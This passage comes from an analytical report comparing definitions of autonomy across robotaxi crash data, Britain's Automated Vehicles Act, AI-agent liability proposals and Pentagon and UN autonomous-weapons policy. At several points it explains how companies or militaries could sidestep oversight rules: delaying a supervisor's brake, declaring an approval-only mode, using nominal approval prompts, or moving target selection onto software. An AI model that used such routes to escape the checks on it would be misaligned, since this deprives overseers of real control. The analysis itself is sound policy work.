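| Between vehicles moving sideways into each other | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it. In their own data, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

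Their study is also a useful check because they work for an institute funded by insurers, not for Waymo. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and used data from 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%, with 64 Waymo crashes in the sample). Waymo said the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses", in a statement quoted in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

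The two analyses agree almost exactly on injury crashes, finding reductions of 81% and 82%, but they differ a lot on individual cities. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by almost half. It also gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, and the two analyses may draw the city's boundary differently. These adjustments are defensible, since downtown streets at night are riskier than quiet suburbs. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports two further peer-reviewed Waymo studies on how time and location affect crash risk. Still, the size of the reduction in a single city depends heavily on such choices. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found no improvement, but they based this on only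 two Waymo crashes.

The evidence is also thin on deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a record of no deaths in 50 million miles doesn't establish much. Almost half of the Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty, which lowers injuries partly because nobody was inside to be hurt. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the cars drove better. Streetsblog points out that crash rates leave out cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. It cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The extra traffic offsets some of the benefit of a lower crash rate per mile.

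None of this seems enough to overturn the main result. Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on similar streets.

### Less supervision and fewer crashes

Waymo's taxis are among the most automated cars on the road, yet they have had fewer crashes per mile than cars with a human in full control. So in at least this case, a higher level of automation did not mean more danger. This doesn't show that removing the supervisor made the taxis safer.

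Testing that would require comparing Waymo's cars with and without a person in the driver's seat. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of Waymo's 89 possibly police-reportable crashes happened outside driverless operation, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate for its other driving. Even with that mileage, a fair comparison would be difficult because companies tend to use test drivers where they trust the system least. Waymo removed its drivers after years of testing, and the low crash rate probably reflects how good the system had become by then. Remote staff still help the cars, but no one in the car is ready to brake.

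Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, also ran driverless Level 4 taxis. In October 2023 one of them dragged a woman about 20 feet after a human-driven car had knocked her into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be serious enough for a possible police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They lacked mileage data for Cruise, so they could not say which company crashed more often. They also warn against applying Waymo's 68% figure to other companies, so it can't be assumed to hold for Level 4 cars in general.

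A supervisor can also become less useful as the system improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early test system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles. Its supervisor stays alert because errors are frequent, and catches 95 of them, leaving five crashes. Engineers then cut the errors to 20, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 12, leaving eight crashes. The car is now more dangerous even though the system makes a fifth as many errors. If the engineers cut the errors to two, there are at most two crashes even with nobody supervising. A supervisor who caught one of those errors would still help, so the improvement comes from the better system, not from removing the supervisor.

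The middle stage of this example is the worrying one for Level 2, because the software may work well enough that the driver gets bored but still need supervision. California's lighter rules for Level 2 rely on the driver to compensate for the software's shortcomings. Uber's operator had three weeks of training, a ban on phone use and a camera pointed at her face, but she still looked away for a third of the drive. Tesla's customers have no such training, but they may supervise better than she did because their cars prompt them to pay attention, which Uber's did not.

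## Britain's legal test for a self-driving vehicle

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide whether a system is self-driving in Britain, rather than the carmaker. The Act became law in May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. It sets a single test instead of using the SAE levels.

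### The two parts of the test

A vehicle passes if its makers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if the feature can actually do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when two conditions hold:

- Equipment of the vehicle, and not an individual, controls its motion.
- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

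This definition is based on oversight, and it names control and monitoring but leaves out approval and audit. It doesn't consider driving skill, so a system that drives badly with nobody watching still counts as travelling autonomously.

The words "safely" and "legally" make skill part of the test. The vehicle must drive to an acceptably safe standard and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which means doing something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. The Secretary of State judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass only for motorways in daylight.

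The rules that apply therefore depend on whether somebody has to watch the road. If so, that person is an ordinary driver and is responsible for the driving. If not, the vehicle needs authorisation, which a British minister would have to refuse if the system drives badly. SAE's scheme has no such performance requirement.

The definition does not reflect how dangerous a vehicle is. The safety requirement makes up for this, but only for vehicles that go through authorisation. The test does not measure how well drivers supervise a driver-assistance system, so an unauthorised car using such a system with a bored driver could easily be more dangerous than an authorised car with no driver.

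### Remote supervisors and the word "immediate"

The Act's definition refers to "an individual" without requiring that person to be in the vehicle. Someone watching from an operations centre can therefore count, even though the Act doesn't explicitly mention remote supervisors. The table applies the definition to six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Is the vehicle travelling autonomously? |
|---|---|
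| A remote driver steers with a joystick | No, because an individual controls its motion |
| A remote supervisor watches the cameras, ready to brake | No, because an individual is monitoring it |
| A remote assistant looks only when the vehicle asks for help | Probably yes |
| Someone in the driving seat ignores the road but will respond to an alarm | Yes |
| Staff review the recordings the next morning | Yes |
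| Nobody oversees the vehicle at all | Yes |

The word "immediate" separates the second row from the third and fourth. It excludes people who will act only after a warning or a request, as well as dispatchers who track where a fleet is. The Act doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. A supervisor who watches ten cars at once and needs five seconds to stop any of them is hard to classify, since a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 67 metres in that time.

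The phrase "with a view to" makes the watcher's purpose matter more than their success. The test concerns what the vehicle is capable of, so authorisation doesn't depend on debatable questions such as whether anyone was monitoring Uber's test car in Tempe while its operator looked at her phone. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), which are guidance and not law, explain that a vehicle isn't capable of travelling autonomously if it needs someone to monitor it for safety or legality. A company therefore can't pass by hiring an inattentive supervisor, or by adding a delay to the supervisor's brake button so that intervention is no longer immediate. A capable vehicle also doesn't fail because a company puts a safety driver in it as a precaution.

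A driverless vehicle also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. But if the operator's staff watched every car, ready to brake, the cars would no longer be travelling autonomously under the definition. The department's notes compare the operator to a bus company that knows where its vehicles are, maintains them and insures them, which suggests a slower kind of oversight.

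### What changes after authorisation

The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company answerable for the way the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Its name appears in a public register.

The authorisation also puts each feature into one of two modes. A "no-user-in-charge" feature can complete a journey without a responsible person in the vehicle. A "user-in-charge" feature needs someone in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. That person has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but is still responsible for things like insurance, roadworthiness and children's seatbelts. The Department for Transport adds that users-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone. The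 immunity does not cover a remote driver, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle.

Suppose an authorised car reaches motorway roadworks that it can't handle. It issues a "transition demand", requiring the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. Ministers must impose requirements designed to ensure that users with disabilities can perceive the demand, that the person has enough time to respond, and that the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime. If the person takes over, they become the driver, but they keep their immunity for the consequences of anything the car did earlier unless their own careless driving contributed.

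If the person doesn't respond, their immunity ends when the period does, and they could be prosecuted for what happens next. But they stay immune if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with their lack of response, which the requirements must also cover. That makes the test stricter than SAE's Level 3, which doesn't require the car to have any last resort for a sleeping user.

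The company doesn't inherit the driver's criminal liability. If its vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State can order it to fix the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Victims' civil claims go first to an insurer. Companies' criminal offences mostly concern information. Giving the government false or misleading safety information, or withholding safety information it requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned of. Senior managers who connive in the original offence also commit it.

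These offences support a system of audit. Ministers can require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities and insurers. The Secretary of State must arrange for incidents that might call for enforcement to be identified and investigated, and must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. Separate inspectors can investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. The Act makes audit a condition of withdrawing the other oversight, although the definition of autonomy does not include it. Most of these duties apply only to authorised vehicles, so they would not have covered a test car with a safety driver, like Uber's.

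### Liability as a check on mislabelling

Making the company answerable discourages it from exaggerating what its system can do, but it also adds to the temptation to understate it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that customers will pay £3,000 extra for a car that lets them stop watching the road. Without supervision, one company's system would cause £1,000 of harm per car, and another's would cause £5,000. If each company had to pay for that harm, the first would gain £2,000 per car from authorisation and the second would lose £2,000. The second would do better to sell its system as driver assistance, so liability would lead only the company with the safer system to seek authorisation.

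The benefit of this depends on the drivers. If they prevent 90% of the harm from the second system, £500 of harm per car remains. If they get bored and prevent only 20%, £4,000 remains, which is four times the harm from the authorised system, and most of it falls on people other than the company. Both companies have labelled their systems correctly, but in the second case the system labelled less autonomous does more harm.

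The second company would profit most if it could charge the £3,000 and leave the driver liable. Two marketing offences are meant to prevent this. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business commits the first offence if it uses them to market an unauthorised one. It commits the second if its marketing is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. For the second offence, the law treats every unauthorised vehicle as unable to do this. California's case over Tesla's product names took more than two years from accusation to decision. A British prosecutor would still have to show that confusion was likely, but the company could not argue that its software was good enough.

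Shifting liability is a fairly good check on exaggeration if the penalties are large. Ministers have yet to set the maximum penalty, which they may tie to turnover. Shifting liability is a poor check on understatement, because the first part of the test depends on what the makers intended, and a company that says it always intended the driver to watch the road doesn't need to seek authorisation. The main pressure to seek it is commercial, since a taxi firm must show that a vehicle is safe without a driver before it can save the cost of one.

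### Implementation by late 2026

This test has not yet been used, because the Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026, according to Bourne (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

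The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the vehicle's design limits. Its standard is a "careful and competent" human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines. Others warned that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits, and manufacturers objected that nobody had defined one.

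The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that British trials will be too small for some time to produce statistically significant results, and that collision figures arrive too late to inform the first decision. Officials will instead assess how vehicles behave in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads. That seems reasonable, given how many miles of driving it takes to estimate death rates. But the department also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will, together, crash as rarely as careful drivers do, which only experience can confirm. The principles don't cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which the department has left to other rules, although it is the part of Level 3 driving that critics worry about most.

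Passenger services are further along. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated taxis and buses, including driverless trials. The Act also allows permits for vehicles still in development, so a permit doesn't prove that a vehicle has passed the test.

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that London's first robotaxi service began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. Uber and the British company Wayve have Transport for London's approval to run up to 15 cars in a one-year supervised trial. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that the companies licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At that point, no operator had completed even the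 first stage of the permit process in London.

Wayve called this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, but a car isn't travelling autonomously under the Act if its driver is watching the road. It would be unfair to say the companies gamed the rules by choosing this licence, since they kept a trained driver in the car and presumably the safety benefit of having one. Their service does show that a company can start selling rides under the older rules while the driver is responsible.

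A driverless service in London will need a government permit and Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would necessarily carry over to London.

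### A proposal to treat AI agents similarly

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a similar approach to harm caused by AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by the range of their tasks, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how much access the agent has to outside tools. The levels therefore combine oversight with capability. Users would generally be liable at Levels 1 to 3, where the user is more clearly in charge, and liability would move towards developers at Levels 4 and 5. However, the brief's summary says the shift begins at Level 3, which suggests that the line would be hard to draw.

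The proposal borrows other parts of the British system. Developers would log what their agents do, and insurers would pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Courts could use the levels to decide how much care to expect from each party. Interface hopes the higher standard at Level 5 would encourage developers to build agents with real control points, such as user approval for financial transactions.

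The Act has one test and two modes, not the levels of autonomy the brief describes. The brief also says the Act makes developers directly liable for driving offences, but the company instead faces regulatory sanctions where a driver would have been prosecuted. These differences make the Act a weaker precedent for a five-step scale, but they don't weaken the basic argument that responsibility should go to whoever is able to prevent the harm.

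A more serious difficulty, which Interface acknowledges, is that no official body authorises AI agents before release, whereas a minister must decide whether a car can drive safely without someone watching it. By adding approval prompts, a developer could move an agent to a lower level and pass liability to users who, like many of Yan's participants, approve things they shouldn't. Without an independent check on whether approval works, the proposal could reward developers for oversight that exists only in name.

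But Interface also warns that if users escape liability whenever they lack control, they may carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents available, so it wants both parties to keep some responsibility. British law similarly withdraws immunity from users who tamper with a vehicle to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to. That rule depends on an authorisation that specifies where the vehicle may drive. An equivalent would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent with a web browser, which might both book flights and edit a company's accounts.

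## The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose its own targets, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. Under British law, by contrast, a car isn't travelling autonomously if someone is watching it and is ready to intervene.

This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy hadn't changed radically, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

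### Who selects the target

The department uses three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

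The category therefore depends mainly on approval. If a person has to choose or accept each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Monitoring only distinguishes supervised autonomous weapons from other autonomous weapons. Audit doesn't affect the category, although the department requires technology that its personnel can audit. People often describe the categories as having a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (fully autonomous).

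A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire, and steer itself during the final approach. Noah Tan gives an example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). When Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate without further instructions. Because people had selected the targets, these drones would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

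Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the operator's role, not on how well the operator performs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon's software picks out 100 targets and gets five of them wrong, for example by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. In one unit, the weapon is autonomous because it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. An alert supervisor stops four of the five mistaken attacks, so the weapon hits one wrong target. In another unit, the weapon is semi-autonomous because it waits for approval, but a tired operator rejects only one of the five, so it hits four wrong targets.

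### Human judgment and senior review

Designers of all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The department doesn't specify a level. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person may exercise this judgment before launch, by assessing the surroundings and deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

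Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this. If it did, the department would have little need for a category of weapons that select their own targets. The official's statement may describe current practice better than it describes the directive. Tan found no reports that the United States deploys fully autonomous weapons for attack, but also no direct statement from the department that it doesn't.

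The department does set some firmer requirements for human judgment. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The department also requires a legal review and realistic tests against adversaries that adapt. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than to the lowest possible level, because the weapon must still meet the military's objectives. The directive sets no figure for what is acceptable.

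Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. An approved weapon needs a new review if the military substantially changes its algorithms, targets or operating environment.

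The table applies the rules to seven invented cases.

| Case | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| A drone suggests targets and attacks those an operator accepts | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| A ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required, because it is defensive |
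| A drone hunts for tanks while an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required |
| A drone hunts for tanks out of radio contact | Autonomous | Required |
| A jammer chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Autonomous | Not required, because its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Software chooses and attacks enemy computers | Outside the directive | Not required |

The exemption for the ship's gun covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, or a base with people on it, against very fast or very numerous attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to weapons that attack equipment rather than people. The list of weapons that need review probably tracks risk better than the three categories do, because it also depends on what a weapon attacks and why.

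However, the defensive exemption relies on supervision when supervising is very difficult. Suppose a ship's crew detects ten missiles 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds, or two seconds per missile, which is enough to switch the gun off if it is obviously malfunctioning but not to check each target carefully. The exemption is still defensible, since waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

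The directive appears to let the military service that wants a weapon make the initial decision about whether the weapon needs senior review. The service has to document its reasons for treating a weapon as exempt, and a working group of officials will advise if asked. Carmakers assign their own SAE levels in a somewhat similar way, but the directive adds a restriction. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

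The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress can therefore audit waivers, but it can't stop the department from granting them.

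The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover every weapon that acts without people. It excludes cyber weapons, so a program that chose a power station by itself and shut down its computers wouldn't need a senior review, even though the blackout could kill hospital patients. It also excludes mines, which can kill someone years after the last soldier has left. Other policies may restrict both.

### A tank formation that scatters

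Tan uses an example to show how hard it can be to tell who selected a target. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to qualify as a "specific target group", so the drones are semi-autonomous when they set off. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

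Tan thinks the directive's examples could suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad a target group. The Department of Defense explicitly says that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. If an operator approves an attack on eight tanks in a field, that approval doesn't allow the drones to attack every tank of the same model.

But they may not be able to tell which tanks are the original eight. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank travels 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the eight could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose four other tanks of the same model are in the area. If the drones attack whichever ones they find, on average a third of the tanks they hit will be ones no operator selected. The commander might not mind if those are enemy tanks too, but some could be friendly if both armies use the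 same model.

How the drones find the tanks therefore affects whether they count as autonomous. If a surveillance aircraft has continuously tracked all eight tanks, the operator's selection arguably still applies and the drones remain semi-autonomous. They also remain semi-autonomous if they send back pictures and wait for an operator to approve each tank again. But if they have lost track of the tanks and attack anything that looks like the right model, the software is selecting the targets and the drones are acting autonomously.

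A provision about homing missiles complicates this. The department treats a missile that locks onto its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using it "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view when its sensor switches on. After a one-minute flight, a tank moving at the same speed will have gone at most 500 metres, so the right tank will probably be in view. After a 20-minute flight, the probability could be much lower and still be the highest the brigade could achieve. Calling the searching swarm semi-autonomous on this basis would stretch the provision, but the directive sets no minimum probability that would exclude it.

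The requirement to stay within the commander's intended time and area doesn't solve the problem either. If the commander wanted every tank in the area destroyed, the drones could comply while attacking tanks that nobody had selected. Tan also warns that if the drones then broke the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation was responsible.

### Harpy, Altius and Kargu-2

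A weapon's capabilities may differ from how soldiers use it and how its maker describes it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The Harpy doesn't need modern AI to recognise its target, because a radar's transmissions reveal its position. It may well be less likely to hit the wrong target than a more sophisticated drone that tries to tell soldiers from civilians with a camera.

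The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can do much more, including recognising and tracking targets and coordinating in swarms. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview that Tan cites, the company's chief executive said that an operator must decide whether to attack each potential target. If so, the military has been using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's definition classes a drone from the 1990s as more autonomous than one that can plan an attack with a swarm.

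The directive's wording makes the Altius hard to classify. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can attack alone but always waits for permission fits both definitions. The requirement for senior review depends on whether the military intends the weapon to function autonomously in any mode.

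A military service could therefore avoid a review by declaring that it will use only the mode that requires approval. That would be gaming the review requirement if a unit later turned the approval off, but not if operators really did approve each target, since their checks may lower the risk. The rule against using exempt weapons in other ways forbids turning the approval off, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a change in a software setting.

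The basic facts about the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, are in dispute. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Tan recounts that a 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the drone's use in Libya's civil war to find and attack supply convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM denies.

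The missing data link doesn't establish whether the Kargu-2's attacks were autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile also attacks without one, and it is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target before launch. Classifying the Kargu-2's attacks would require knowing whether a person had selected those particular convoys or had only sent the drone to look for convoys. A record of how the targets were selected could show this, but a video of the strike probably couldn't.

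### Weapons and the software that directs them

Tan believes the existing definitions need clarifying but not replacing. He wants the department to explain how tightly bounded a target group must be, how the categories apply to current weapons, and where newer uses of AI belong. One such use is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyse incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders.

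In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the Pentagon's definition to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone, although the software that commands the drones may soon make the lethal decision. They would define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", whether part of a munition or software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

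Suppose a program watches the video from 50 drones, picks out a truck, and orders the nearest drone to destroy it. The drone only flies where the program sends it, so it hasn't selected a target. It doesn't fit the semi-autonomous category either, because the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the truck. The program selected the truck, but a developer could argue that the program isn't a weapon, and the directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons.

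An official could reply that the drone and the program together form one weapon system, which would be autonomous under the current text. CSIS accepts that the existing test depends on the human's role, not on the system's components, so its proposal is also partly a clarification. Putting it in writing would still be worthwhile because it would stop a developer from avoiding senior review by moving target selection from the drone to a server.

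The proposed definition would not cover software that recommends targets to a person who accepts nearly all of them. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people may have been working in parallel, so this rate isn't evidence that anyone approved targets carelessly. At that pace, though, the system's safety depends heavily on how much time each person has and how much they check.

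CSIS wants a wider definition partly so that the military can adopt this software faster. It estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that one small-drone attack typically takes three to six people. Letting software coordinate the drones would free many of those people. CSIS also warns that the United States is falling behind because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". But in the same brief it says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. This inconsistency weakens the warning, but CSIS's argument about where target selection happens doesn't depend on that warning.

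### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the meaning of "fully autonomous weapon" became part of a public dispute. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It later reportedly asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them.

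On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two federal courts on 9 March. A district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied Anthropic's request for a stay, a decision the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction.

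As of late April, there was no public evidence that the department had put Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. The disagreement was about what the department might do later and who would decide.

Amodei's objection was about capability, but the uses he refused are defined by oversight. "Fully autonomous" isn't one of the directive's categories. If the term covers only weapons with no supervisor, a contract prohibiting them could still let Claude select targets for a weapon that an operator can halt. Claude would make the same mistakes with a supervisor as without one, and the supervisor might not catch them. The contract could also let Claude recommend targets to an operator who must approve each one, which is safer only if the operator rejects enough of the bad recommendations.

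### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which ended on 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. The memorandum directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. They must also make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. That would make it harder for a supplier to enforce restrictions like Anthropic's.

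The White House also requires these AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to take corrective action as needed. The definition covers monitoring and audit but doesn't require approval, so a weapon that selects its own targets could meet it.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, which might then restrict the use of their bases. He added that an adversary might trigger such an incident by manipulating a weapon the military had fielded too quickly. Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the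 central role of human decisions into law.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes draft rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the existing review process into law and repeat the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

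These rules would strengthen monitoring and audit, and the records could help settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2. The rules would not require a person to approve every target, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment involves. The rules' effect would depend largely on how strictly the department interpreted the duty to allow supervision, since a drone that has lost radio contact can't receive an order to stop.

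There was no public sign of a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department could have issued one without publishing it. It must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but that wouldn't necessarily make the new text public. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 definitions still apply.

The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October.

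## Definitions proposed in the United Nations weapons talks

Unlike the Pentagon's definition, a treaty definition needs wording that governments with very different arsenals will accept. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. International law still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in 2025, according to ASIL Insights (2025), a publication of the American Society of International Law.

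The definition of autonomy determines which weapons any later rules will apply to. A government that wants to keep a weapon can argue for an exception or argue that the weapon is not autonomous.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The user doesn't choose the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will happen.

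This definition is based on oversight, specifically the absence of human approval. The classification doesn't depend on whether a crew watches the weapon and can stop it, or on how sophisticated the weapon is. The ICRC has said that even some mines qualify, since a mine "selects" whoever steps on it.

The definition therefore covers many weapons that armies already own, including air-defence guns, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could attack by themselves under human supervision. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how the US military came to deploy weapons that operate autonomously from detecting a target to engaging it.

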